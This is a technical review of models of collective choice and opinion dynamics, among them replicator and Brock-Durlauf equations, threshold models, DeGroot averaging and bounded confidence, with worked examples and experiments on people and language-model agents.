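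When a population mixes models that respond differently, one model may influence the final choice more than the others. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Is the Influencer?* with a naming game for 24 agents. Each agent sees three meaningless five-letter labels and the last 20 labels it has heard. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a label to a randomly chosen listener. The instructions don't mention a reward or a goal of reaching agreement.

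In each run, the researchers mixed eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Anthropic's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. At the start, they filled each agent's memory with its own model's label, so every label had a share of one third. They tested seven families with 108 runs each. In every family, the population agreed most often on the strongest model's label and least often on the weakest model's.

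With two labels and 12 agents from each of two models, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of runs in the four families tested. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, much closer to equal chances.

Minegishi and colleagues found that agents say the most common label in their memory more often than its share of that memory, and that larger models do this more strongly. A larger model can therefore win even when no label is better than another, because its agents keep saying their original label as other labels enter their memories, and the smaller models' agents hear that label more consistently. Minegishi and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which improves with model size, but they did not test that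 explanation separately.

They describe the population with a replicator equation in which each label k has a strength w_k:

dx_k/dt = x_k · (w_k · x_k − Σ_l w_l · x_l²)

If two labels have equal strength, this equation is the one for majorities of three multiplied by a constant, and the tipping point is 50%. If the strengths differ, A spreads once its share exceeds w_B/(w_A + w_B). The estimated strengths for the largest and smallest models in Google's Gemma 4 family are 3.44 and 2.52, which would put the tipping point for the larger model's label at about 42%. That label would therefore spread even if a slight minority preferred it at first.

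Chance still matters in a group of 24, so the largest Gemma model's label won only 78% of the three-label runs. The equation's predictions for each round correlated at 0.65 with the actual changes, although the researchers had estimated the strengths from the same runs. Unlike committed agents, the larger models' agents changed what they said during the game, but in the two-label runs they changed much less than the smaller models' agents. The experiment covers only well-mixed groups that exchange single labels, so a stronger model may not have the same advantage in a network, in open conversation or on questions with a correct answer.

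## Private preference against social pressure

In most of the models so far, agents don't care which alternative they end up with. An agent with a private preference may still go along with the others if it would lose more by disagreeing than it would gain from the alternative it prefers. Economists describe this trade-off with a utility function, a formula for how much an agent gains from each choice, and assume that the agent makes the choice with the larger gain.

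### A reward for agreeing

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, give each agent a utility with three parts: a private value, a reward for agreeing with others, and a random term. Let m be A's lead over B, which is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. When 60 of 100 agents choose A, m = 0.2. The utilities are

A: h + Jm + random term

B: −h − Jm + random term

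Here h is half of A's private advantage over B, and J is the strength of the social reward. An agent choosing A gains when A leads and loses when B leads. The random term covers everything else that affects the choice, such as mood or circumstances.

Apart from the random terms, A is better than B by 2(h + Jm). Brock and Durlauf assume that the difference between the two random terms follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one. An agent then chooses A with probability

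p = 1/(1 + e^(−2β(h + Jm)))

where β measures how strongly agents respond to differences in utility. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high β they nearly always choose the better alternative. In a large population, the resulting lead is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which simplifies to tanh(β(h + Jm)). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-curve that runs from −1 to 1. In equilibrium, the lead that agents respond to must equal the lead that their choices produce:

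m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

Unlike the power formula, this rule allows an agent to disagree with everyone else. With h = 0 and βJ = 1.5, an agent chooses B about 5% of the time when all the others choose A.

### Several outcomes from the same preferences

The equilibria are the points where the curve tanh(β(h + Jm)), plotted against m, meets the diagonal. The curve is steepest where h + Jm = 0, with slope βJ. If βJ is below 1, the curve always rises more slowly than the diagonal, so it crosses the diagonal once and there is one equilibrium.

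If βJ is above 1 and h = 0, the curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle but flattens towards both ends, so it crosses the diagonal three times. When agents revise one at a time, the outer crossings are stable and the middle one is a tipping point. The slope of the response function at an even split is also βJ, so βJ = 1 is the same threshold as f = 1 in the power formula.

A private preference shifts the curve sideways. With βh = 0.1, 55% of agents would choose A if there were no social influence. With social influence of βJ = 1.5, the same preferences lead to either 95% or 10% choosing A, depending on whether the share choosing A starts above or below a tipping point at about 40%.

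As A's private advantage grows, the tipping point and the lower equilibrium move closer together until they meet and vanish. With βJ = 1.5, this happens when about 60% of agents would choose A on their own. If A gradually improves in a population that has settled on B, the share choosing A therefore rises slowly to 21% and then jumps to 96%. If A then gets worse, most of the population keeps choosing it until fewer than 40% would do so on their own.

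*Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) applies a similar model to buyers who face a posted price. It cites the economist Gary Becker's suggestion that multiple equilibria may explain why some sellers don't raise their prices even though demand always exceeds supply. A small price increase could make demand collapse.

*Integrating economic and psychological insights in binary choice models with social interactions* points out that the logistic distribution isn't essential. Other distributions also give several equilibria if the curve is steep enough where it crosses the diagonal.

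### Thresholds

If each agent's random term stays the same across revisions, each agent has a threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes it as the point where the benefits of joining others begin to exceed the costs.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. These two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the riot ends with the first person because nobody else will join a single rioter.

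For any set of thresholds, let F(r) be the proportion of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a proportion r riots now, F(r) will riot in the next round, so the riot stops growing where F(r) = r, which is again where a curve crosses the diagonal. Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 in a crowd of 100. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

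Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and random crowds of 100 gather. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, so two cities with the same attitudes could have very different histories of rioting.

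Real crowds may be less sensitive than this to small changes in the group, because people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. For example, if one bystander joins on impulse in the crowd where the riot stalled, there are two rioters, so the people with threshold 2 join, and the rest follow.

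Thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to relate the women's thresholds to their characteristics, and then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model predicted adoption better than standard statistical methods only when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. In those cases it was often very accurate. But this was not a true forecast, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women adopted.

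### When the worse alternative prevails

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective decision-making with local social influence*, study private value and social pressure on networks. An agent with n_A neighbours choosing A and n_B choosing B has the utilities

U_A = v_A(1 + k_A n_A) and U_B = v_B(1 + k_B n_B)

The private values v_A and v_B are the same for everyone, and k_A and k_B are the strengths of social influence. Pressure depends on the number of neighbours who choose an alternative, whereas in Brock and Durlauf's model it depends on the share. One randomly selected agent at a time revises its choice and picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(U_A − U_B))).

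To find how often each arrangement of choices occurs, Liu and Chen use a potential function, which assigns a single number φ to each arrangement. If all links have equal weight,

φ = v_A · (agents choosing A) + v_B · (agents choosing B) + k_A v_A · (links between two agents choosing A) + k_B v_B · (links between two agents choosing B)

When an agent switches from B to A, its utility changes by U_A − U_B. The switch also creates n_A links between agents choosing A and removes n_B links between agents choosing B, so φ changes by exactly the same amount. Revisions therefore tend to raise φ. In the long run, the probability of an arrangement s is

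P(s) = e^(βφ(s)) / Σ e^(βφ(s′))

where the sum runs over all possible arrangements. Physicists call this the Gibbs distribution. As with Kirman's ants, the population moves between any two adjacent states equally often in both directions.

The sum has 2^N terms for N agents, so Liu and Chen simplify it by assuming that β is close to zero, which they call weak selection. If d is the average number of neighbours, the average share of A is approximately

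1/2 + (β/4) · [v_A − v_B + (d/2)(k_A v_A − k_B v_B)]

The factor d/2 appears because agents with β = 0 choose at random, so on average half of an agent's neighbours choose each alternative. A prevails, meaning that its average share is above one half, if the expression in square brackets is positive. This requires

k_A > (2/d)(v_B/v_A − 1) + k_B v_B/v_A

Suppose A has a private value of 1, B has a private value of 1.2, agents have four neighbours on average, and k_B = 0.1. The threshold for k_A is then 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, above which A prevails despite being the inferior alternative. With 20 neighbours, the threshold falls to 0.14, because social pressure grows with the number of neighbours while private value stays the same.

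Liu and Chen also let the population alternate between a sparse network with an average of four neighbours and a dense one with 20. They kept the ratio of private values at 1.2, with k_A = 0.15 and k_B = 0.1. At these values, B prevails on the sparse network and A on the dense one. When the population alternates, the outcome depends on the average number of neighbours over time, so A prevails if the population spends more than about 58% of its time in the dense network.

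Under weak selection, the alternative that "prevails" may have only slightly more than half the population. In the example with four neighbours, A's average share is just 50.4% when k_A = 0.3 and β = 0.1. Assuming weak selection also excludes feedback strong enough to produce several stable outcomes. With k_A = 0.22, the mean equation has more than one stable share only if β is above about 3. Liu and Chen could study stronger selection only by simulation, and found that it magnified whichever advantage existed under weak selection.

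If every agent has the same number of neighbours, this follows from the potential function. Any arrangement in which n of N agents choose A has a mirror image, in which every agent makes the opposite choice. Their values of φ differ by (2n − N) times the expression in square brackets. If that expression is positive, every arrangement with a majority for A is more likely than its mirror image, whatever the value of β.

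The size of the advantage depends on β. With 100 agents and k_A = 0.3, consensus on A is 1.2 times as likely as consensus on B at β = 0.01, and about nine million times as likely at β = 1. However, the Gibbs distribution describes only the very long run. If β is high enough to produce two stable outcomes, a large population that starts near consensus on B may stay there longer than anyone could observe.

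### Agents who anticipate the outcome

When a choice is hard to reverse, agents may care more about the final share than the current one. Brock and Durlauf's agents predict m, and an equilibrium is a prediction that comes true if everyone acts on it. *A Dynamic Game Model of Collective Choice in Multi-Agent Systems* (Salhab, Malhamé and Le Ny, 2015) extends this idea to agents that start at different points on a plane and must reach one of several destinations by a deadline. Each agent tries to limit both the effort of moving and its distance from the group's average position.

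Each agent assumes a path for the group's average and chooses its own best route given that path. The assumption is consistent if the chosen routes produce the same average path. In one example with 500 agents and two destinations, three final splits were consistent: 89% to 11%, 40% to 60%, and everyone at the second destination. Foresight alone doesn't determine the outcome, because agents also need to expect the same split.

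*Dynamic Collective Choice* (Salhab, Le Ny and Malhamé, 2016) compares selfish agents with agents that jointly minimise their total cost. In a simulation of 400 agents, 18% went to the less popular destination when there was no social effect. As the social effect became stronger, this minority shrank to zero among selfish agents. The cooperating agents split more evenly and had a lower average cost.

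The even split seems to depend on an unusual assumption. Salhab and colleagues penalized agents for their distance from a target, which they set at 3.5 times the average position rather than at the average itself. With destinations at −10 and 10, if everyone is at 10, the target is at 35 and each agent is 25 away from it. If half are at each destination, the target is at 0 and each agent is 10 away. A selfish agent takes the target as given and moves towards it, even though the group would do better by splitting. If the target were the average itself, agents would face no social penalty when everyone chose the same destination, so splitting would lose this advantage.

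In Brock and Durlauf's model, a planner who maximises total utility favours agreement more strongly than selfish agents do. When an agent joins the majority, both the agent and the majority gain from agreeing. A selfish agent considers only its own gain, while the planner counts both and so acts as if J, the strength of social influence, were twice as large.

The same gap exists in Liu and Chen's model. If each agent in the example above has exactly four neighbours, everyone is better off with consensus on A than on B once k_A exceeds 0.17, but agents choose A more often than B only once k_A exceeds 0.22.

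### Paying people to agree

In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) tested how people balance their own preferences against the need to agree. They placed 36 students in a computer network, where each could choose red or blue and change colour as often as they liked for one minute. The students saw only their neighbours' colours, and they earned money only if all 36 agreed in time.

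Some students earned more if the group agreed on red, and others earned more if it agreed on blue. A student with a weak preference earned $1.25 if the group agreed on their preferred color and $0.75 if it agreed on the other. With a strong preference, the amounts were $1.50 and $0.50. The group reached consensus in 55 of 81 games, after an average of 44 seconds.

| Games | Reached consensus |
|---|---|
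| Two equal groups with opposite preferences | 31 of 54 |
| Well-connected minority against the rest | 24 of 27 |
| Weak preferences on both sides | 19 of 27 |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 14 of 27 |
| Strong preferences on one side, weak on the other | 22 of 27 |

The first two rows divide the 81 games by network, and the other three divide the same games by pay. In the minority games, the 6, 9 or 14 students with the most neighbours preferred one colour and everyone else preferred the other. All 24 minority games that reached consensus ended with the minority's colour, although the majority's colour usually spread first. When preferences were strong on only one side, that side won 18 of the 22 games that reached consensus.

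Two groups of equal size that preferred different colours agreed more often when most links ran between the groups (14 of 18 games) than when links were balanced or mostly within groups (17 of 36). Kearns and colleagues suggest that students who saw opposition to their preferred colour tried the other one earlier.

They also simulated agents that choose a colour with probability proportional to its pay times its share among their neighbours. This is the power formula with f = 1 and a private advantage of 0.51 for weak preferences or 1.10 for strong ones. The simulated times to consensus correlated with the students' times at 0.60. Under the mean equation for this rule, a minority of six would lose if everyone saw everyone else and both sides had equally strong preferences. The minority's success in the experiment therefore probably came from its position in the network.

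Students who held out longer for their preferred colour against their neighbours tended to earn more, but even the highest earner accepted the lower amount in 27 of the 55 successful games. The same 36 students played all the games in one session, so the results may not hold for other groups. Most real groups can also benefit from agreement without being unanimous.

### Shares and welfare

In a game with weak preferences and a minority of six, the 36 students earned $30 in total if they agreed on the minority's colour and $42 if they agreed on the majority's. They could therefore all choose the same colour even though 30 of them preferred the other. But all of them preferred this result to no agreement, which earned them nothing.

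Outside the laboratory, we often see people's choices without knowing how much they value agreement. In the earlier population, 55% would choose A on their own and 95% choose it under social influence. If agreement is a real benefit, as with a shared messaging service, social influence makes agents better off, by an average of about four times A's private advantage over B.

Now suppose that others punish disagreement instead of rewarding agreement. We can represent this by subtracting J from the utility of both choices, so that an agent gains nothing if everyone agrees with it and loses 2J if everyone disagrees. Since both utilities fall by the same amount, nobody's decision changes and 95% still choose A. We therefore cannot tell from the shares alone whether others reward agreement or punish disagreement. But under punishment, agents are worse off than they would be without social influence,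 by about 3.5 times A's private advantage.

Policies such as subsidies for health products and school vouchers are harder to evaluate when one person's decision affects others. In *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya develop methods for estimating how such policies affect demand and welfare.

Granovetter gives an example of a group doing what most of its members don't want. The sociologist David Matza interviewed delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law or particularly want to. None could admit this without losing status, so each joined in once others had started. Their thresholds for stealing cars were low, and Matza learned only by interviewing them that most would have preferred not to.

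The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran argues that it can keep unpopular policies and governments in place, because opponents who hide their views don't know how many others share them. If a few people speak out, it becomes safer for others to do so, and support can collapse suddenly. Kuran used this argument to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

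In the population with two stable outcomes, 55% would choose A on their own, but few people would guess this while only 10% openly choose it. If some event pushes the share openly choosing A above 40%, it rises to 95%, which overstates private support.

The argument is hard to test on real revolutions. Experimenters can infer private preferences from choices people make alone, as Dvorak and Fischbacher did, but few such records exist for people living under a repressive government. Once the government has fallen, people have a reason to claim they always opposed it. Anonymous surveys and secret ballots help only if people trust that nobody can trace their answers.

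Slee (2012) notes in the critical essay *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* how prominent cascade models became in debates about the Arab Spring. But a sudden change in public choices can also have causes other than hidden preferences. A crowd can grow because protest has become less dangerous, which lowers people's thresholds without revealing any hidden preference. Others may have sincerely supported the government because they took its apparent popularity as evidence in its favour, and changed their minds when they saw the protests.

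## Networks and unequal influence

When opinions are positions on a scale, agents who disagree can compromise on a position that is closer to some agents' opinions than to others'. In DeGroot's model, every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it sees, usually including its own. The weights represent whom each agent listens to and how much.

### Averaging in a group of three

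Let W_ij be the influence weight that agent i gives agent j, with each agent's weights adding up to 1. If x(t) now stands for the list of all opinions after t rounds, instead of a share, the model is

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl rate a proposal from 0 to 10 and use these weights:

| | Weight on Ann | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
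| Carl | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Ann, Ben and Carl start at 2, 6 and 10. Ann's next opinion is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8, while Ben moves to 5.2 and Carl to 7.6. After two rounds they are at 3.3, 4.7 and 6.2, and after ten they are all within 0.04 of 4, well below their initial average of 6.

We can predict the consensus of 4 by finding a weighted average of the three opinions that stays the same from round to round. Its weights v must satisfy v = vW, so v is the left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. Everyone gives Ben a weight of 0.2, so v_Ben = 0.2. Carl's weight satisfies v_Carl = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 v_Carl, which gives 0.15, and Ann has the remaining 0.65. The consensus is therefore 0.65 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.15 × 10 = 4.

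An agent's long-run influence depends on the influence of the agents who listen to it. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) traces this idea to measures of prestige that sociologists introduced in the 1950s. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (2020), a short version of that paper, relates it to how Google computes the importance of websites. If links run both ways and every agent gives its neighbours equal weight, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours, as in the voter model when the agent who copies is chosen before the neighbour it copies.

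### Speed and conditions for agreement

Ann, Ben and Carl initially differ from their eventual consensus by −2, +2 and +6. Each round multiplies these differences by 0.6, the second-largest eigenvalue of W. In larger groups, disagreement is a mixture of patterns that shrink at different speeds. Eventually, most of the remaining disagreement follows the slowest-shrinking pattern, whose size is multiplied by |λ₂| each round, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. Disagreement then halves every ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, or about every 1.4 rounds in the example.

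Groups are slow to agree with each other when their members listen mostly to their own group. Suppose the members of two equal groups each give a weight of 0.95 to their own group's average and 0.05 to the other group's. Members of the same group agree after one round, but the gap between the groups shrinks by only 10% per round and takes 6.6 rounds to halve. With a weight of 0.01 on the other group, halving the gap takes 34 rounds. *Networks* (2016), a survey of the economics literature, also describes slow agreement among people who associate mainly with others like themselves.

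Averaging with fixed weights always ends in consensus if every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, and the network is not periodic. A network is periodic if the lengths of all its loops share a common factor greater than 1. In the married couple who always follow each other, the only loop has length two, so spouses who start at 2 and 10 swap opinions forever. The second eigenvalue is −1, so their disagreement changes sign every round but never shrinks. A connected network cannot be periodic if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

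Consensus is also possible if influence runs only one way. If Ann ignored the other two, they would both end up at her opinion of 2. But if two groups each ignore all outsiders, each can reach its own consensus and the population stays divided.

Weights may also change over time, as when people talk to different friends each day. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions still can't grow, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers it combines. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) notes that mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee opinions will settle, but no condition that covers every case.

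### Averaging compared with copying

In the voter model as Shirzadi and colleagues define it, an agent copies one neighbour at random, with probabilities proportional to the same weights. Suppose Ann starts with B, and Ben and Carl start with A. Ann's probability of choosing A in the next round is 0.2, which is the weighted average of the choices she sees if A counts as 1 and B as 0. The probabilities of choosing A therefore follow x(t+1) = Wx(t), as opinions do in DeGroot's model.

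In both models these numbers approach 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 for everyone. Under averaging, all three agents end up with opinion 0.35, a compromise closer to B. Under copying, all three end up choosing A in 35% of runs and B in the other 65%. The average over many runs is therefore not enough to tell the two processes apart.

Copying can also take much longer than averaging to produce agreement. If 100 agents give everyone equal weight, averaging produces consensus in one round, but if the agents copy one at a time, starting from a 60 to 40 split, consensus takes about 67 rounds. The second eigenvalue of W describes how fast the agents' probabilities of choosing A become equal, but under copying this can happen long before the agents make the same choice.

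### Attachment to an initial opinion

DeGroot's model predicts consensus in any connected, non-periodic network, yet many real communities stay divided. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) discusses this puzzle as the Abelson diversity problem, after the psychologist Robert Abelson. One solution, which Friedkin and Johnsen proposed in 1990, is that people never entirely let go of the opinion they started with. In their model,

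x(t+1) = SWx(t) + (I − S)x(0)

Here I is the identity matrix, and S is a diagonal matrix of the agents' susceptibilities s, each a number from 0 to 1. An agent with s = 0.8 weights the usual average by 0.8 and its own initial opinion by 0.2. An agent with s = 1 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with s = 0 is a committed agent.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl all have the same susceptibility s, and let c be the fraction of their initial disagreement that remains once their opinions stop changing. Averaging alone would reduce the disagreement from c to 0.6c. But each person gives the average a weight of only s and their initial opinion a weight of 1 − s, so c = 0.6sc + (1 − s). Therefore c = (1 − s)/(1 − 0.6s), which is 0.38 for s = 0.8.

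| Susceptibility | Ann's final opinion | Ben's final opinion | Carl's final opinion | Number above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 2 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 2 |

In a connected network, disagreement is permanent only if at least two attached agents start with different opinions. If Carl alone is attached, even slightly, all three eventually reach his initial opinion of 10. The others pull him down each round, but his attachment brings him part of the way back to 10, and the others have no attachment to their own initial opinions.

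*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated susceptibility in groups of five language-model agents. For 20 rounds, the agents discussed what kind of person a fictional Noah was, and software scored each message from negative to positive. The prompts reminded the agents of their initial opinions, but average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so the agents were only weakly attached to those opinions. These estimates are rough because each discussion provides about 95 revisions to estimate 25 parameters.

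### Listening only to similar agents

Disagreement can also last because people ignore opinions too far from their own. Modellers call this bounded confidence. In the model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, each agent moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own, including its own, and all agents update at the same time.

Suppose six agents start at 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each listens only to opinions at most 2 points away:

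| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

At first, a chain of influence connects all six agents, and the two in the middle move closer together. But each also listens to agents further out, who pull the two more than 2 points apart in the third round and break the chain permanently. If agents listened to opinions up to 3 points away, all six would agree on 5.

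Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues proposed a version in which agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions are close enough, each agent moves towards the other, for example to the midpoint. The order of meetings can then determine the number of clusters. If the agents at 3 and 4 meet first, and then those at 6 and 7, the opinions become 1, 3.5, 3.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 9. Agents with different opinions are now all more than 2 points apart, so opinions stop changing and the population stays in four clusters. If the outer pairs meet first, the same six agents can end in two clusters, at about 2.7 and 7.3. Opinions also settle when some agents are more tolerant than others, according to a proof in *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024).

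### Cutting links over disagreement

In bounded confidence models, agents who have stopped listening to each other can start again if their opinions move closer. People may also end a relationship over a disagreement and find a new friend who shares their view. Starnini and colleagues list such changes to the network among the basic mechanisms of opinion dynamics.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents choose A and 40 choose B, and 96 of the 200 links between them join agents who disagree. At each step, we pick a disagreeing link at random. With probability r, one of its two agents cuts it and links to someone who shares its choice. Otherwise, one agent copies the other. If r = 1, each step removes one disagreeing link, so after 96 steps no links remain between supporters of A and supporters of B, and the shares are still 60 and 40. If r = 0, this is the voter model on a fixed network, and a connected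 population ends in consensus.

Richard Durrett and colleagues studied this process in 2012 and found that the outcome changes abruptly at a critical value of r. One alternative takes over almost the whole population when r is below this value, while the network splits into two camps whose sizes are close to the initial shares when r is above it. Cutting links can therefore preserve a minority that would otherwise have disappeared, but its members lose all contact with the majority.

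### From opinions to shares

To get from opinions to shares, we need a rule for choosing. The simplest is that an agent chooses A if its opinion is above 5 and B otherwise. Ben and Carl start above 5 and Ann starts below it, so two of the three choose A at first. Under DeGroot averaging, Ben switches to B in the second round and Carl in the fourth, and then everyone chooses B.

A majority can lose in this way even if all agents have equal influence. Suppose 60 of 100 agents are at 6 and 40 are at 1. The average is 4, so if everyone gives everyone equal weight, all 100 choose B. The minority wins because it holds its opinion more strongly, which affects the average. In the voter model and in majority models, agents see only each other's choices, so strength of opinion has no effect.

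The cutoff also makes shares very sensitive to small differences. If the 60 agents were at 8 instead, the average would be 5.2 and everyone would choose A. With attachment or bounded confidence, opinions stay spread out, so fewer agents are likely to cross the cutoff together. The two clusters at 3.4 and 6.6, for example, produce an even split.

Agents may instead choose with some randomness. If an agent with opinion 4 chooses A 40% of the time, about 40% of a group whose members all hold opinion 4 will choose A. A nearly even split in choices therefore doesn't prove that people hold different opinions.

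### Do people average?

DeGroot's agents don't correct for hearing the same information more than once. If Ann and Ben both repeat something Carl told them, an averaging agent who listens to all three may count it three times. A Bayesian agent would work out from the network where each opinion came from and count the information once.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared the two kinds of agent in experiments with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at ITAM, a leading university in Mexico City. Subjects played in groups of seven. The experimenters showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with the colours reversed, and picked one at random. Each subject privately saw one ball from the chosen bag, and its colour matched the bag's majority colour with probability 5/7.

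Each subject then guessed which bag it was. In later rounds, which averaged six per game, subjects saw all their neighbours' past guesses and guessed again. They also had a map of the whole network and earned money for correct guesses. Each group played on three networks, which the researchers designed to separate the two kinds of behaviour.

Because subjects saw guesses rather than degrees of belief, "DeGroot" here means following the majority of one's own and one's neighbours' last guesses. This rule can keep a group stuck on a wrong guess if it is what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Suppose three friends are linked to one another, and each also knows one outsider. If all three make the same wrong guess, each sees at least three wrong guesses out of four, counting their own, so none of them ever changes.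 A Bayesian would realise that her friends' repeated guesses contain no new information, but that a change in the outsider's guess might reveal what people further away had seen.

| | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|
| Clans that stayed with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Subjects who could work out which colour most of the group had seen, but followed their neighbours away from it | 94.5% | 60.0% |
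| Estimated share of Bayesians | 10% | 50% |

The evidence is strong that villagers follow the majority, but weaker on how many students are Bayesian. The standard errors for the last row are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. The difference in how often clans stayed wrong is much too large to be due to chance, although it is based on only 74 cases in India and 33 in Mexico. The groups also differed in more than education, so the experiment cannot show why the students behaved differently.

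The researchers also measured how often subjects failed to copy a neighbour who saw everything the subject saw and more. They took this to be a mistake for a Bayesian. Villagers failed to copy such a neighbour 83% of the time and students 55%. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024) proved in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* that copying isn't always best. If another neighbour has access to different information, it may be better to use that information at once than to wait a round for the well-informed neighbour to react. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks and changes none of the results.

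These experiments test majority following more than averaging. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite a closer test of averaging by Corazzini and colleagues, in which people in networks of four could pass on exact numbers and had to estimate the average of everyone's initial signals. People counted some signals more than once in their final estimates, as DeGroot's model predicts.

Clans may be common outside the laboratory. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with initial signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, 20% to 25% of households got stuck, and in one village more than 45% did. Following the majority can therefore leave a village divided even if nobody has a private reason to prefer either answer.

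### Language models: speed and destination

Two 2026 studies of language-model agents seem to conflict on whether the network matters. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that the network predicts how quickly agents agree. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that the network explains almost nothing about the outcome.

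Yazici and colleagues had 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted self-confident agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8 and open-minded agents to give theirs a weight of 0.6, and to divide the rest equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored each message from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

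Disagreement shrank exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|). But the final opinion didn't match the average that DeGroot's model predicts. The model correctly predicted whether the final opinion would be for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The topic mattered more. Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the bias was towards being in favour.

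The match with the eigenvalue partly tests whether agents follow instructions. To get a wider range of eigenvalues, Yazici and colleagues varied the weight that self-confident agents were told to give themselves. Raising this weight raises |λ₂|, but it also means instructing agents to change their minds more slowly. Separately, they found that agents agreed faster in networks with more links.

Dhayalkar measured how eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, revise their confidence in a claim. Each model saw its own earlier estimate and another participant's, then gave a new one. If a model averaged the two estimates, the new one would lie between them. Depending on the model, it fell outside that range in 22% to 68% of cases. Some of this was not due to influence, because the models also changed their estimates when simply asked to reconsider. After adjusting for that, the figures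 were 4% to 38%.

Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents on 27 networks for 30 rounds. These agents followed a rule fitted to the models' answers, because running the models themselves would have cost too much. The largest populations of actual models had 12 agents.

| | Yazici and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running a language model | 20 | 12 |
| Agents following a fitted rule | none | 10,000 |
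| What an agent sees | its neighbours' written messages | one neighbour's percentage |
| Measure of the network | second-largest eigenvalue of W | algebraic connectivity |
| Outcome compared with it | time for disagreement to halve | final average opinion |

Both papers write their network measure as λ₂, but in one it is the algebraic connectivity and in the other it is the second eigenvalue of W. Algebraic connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. Better-connected networks have a higher algebraic connectivity and usually a lower second eigenvalue of W.

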